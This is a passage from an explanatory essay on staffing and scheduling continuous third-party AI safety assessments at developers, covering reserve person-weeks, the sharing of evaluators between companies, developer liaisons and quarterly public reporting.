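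Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments should be continuous. Developers keep changing their models, monitors and permissions, so the report from a three-week visit may describe a system that no longer exists by the time it comes out. Evaluators who stay can notice changes, follow up surprises and check whether a repair still works months later. They also already know the company's systems when an incident happens, and that knowledge would have saved METR and Redwood some of their six days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, with extra investigations after serious incidents, and accept periodic visits only as a temporary substitute.

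This would add much more to the evaluators' own commitments. A team of six has 78 person-weeks in a quarter. If an incident could occupy three of them for six weeks, or 18 person-weeks, the team can plan only 60 person-weeks of regular work. That is a reserve margin of 30%, twice the invented testing team's. A team that planned regular work for all 78 would have to choose between investigating the incident and finishing its quarterly report.

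Teams at different companies could lend each other people, but perhaps not when they needed them most. If incidents at several companies come to light together, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in, every team needs its spare people at the same time. The borrowing company would also have to clear evaluators who usually work at what it may see as its main competitor.

Developers would also have to set aside time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint a liaison and use standard contracts so that visits take less staff time. Otherwise, an already overloaded safety team would have to answer the evaluators' questions during its busiest weeks, which would worsen the staff shortage the check was meant to find.

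An evaluator that promises quarterly reports could publish the same figures it asks developers for, including its available person-weeks, the work it has promised and anything it has cut. METR already does part of this when it reports how many people worked on an assessment and for how long.
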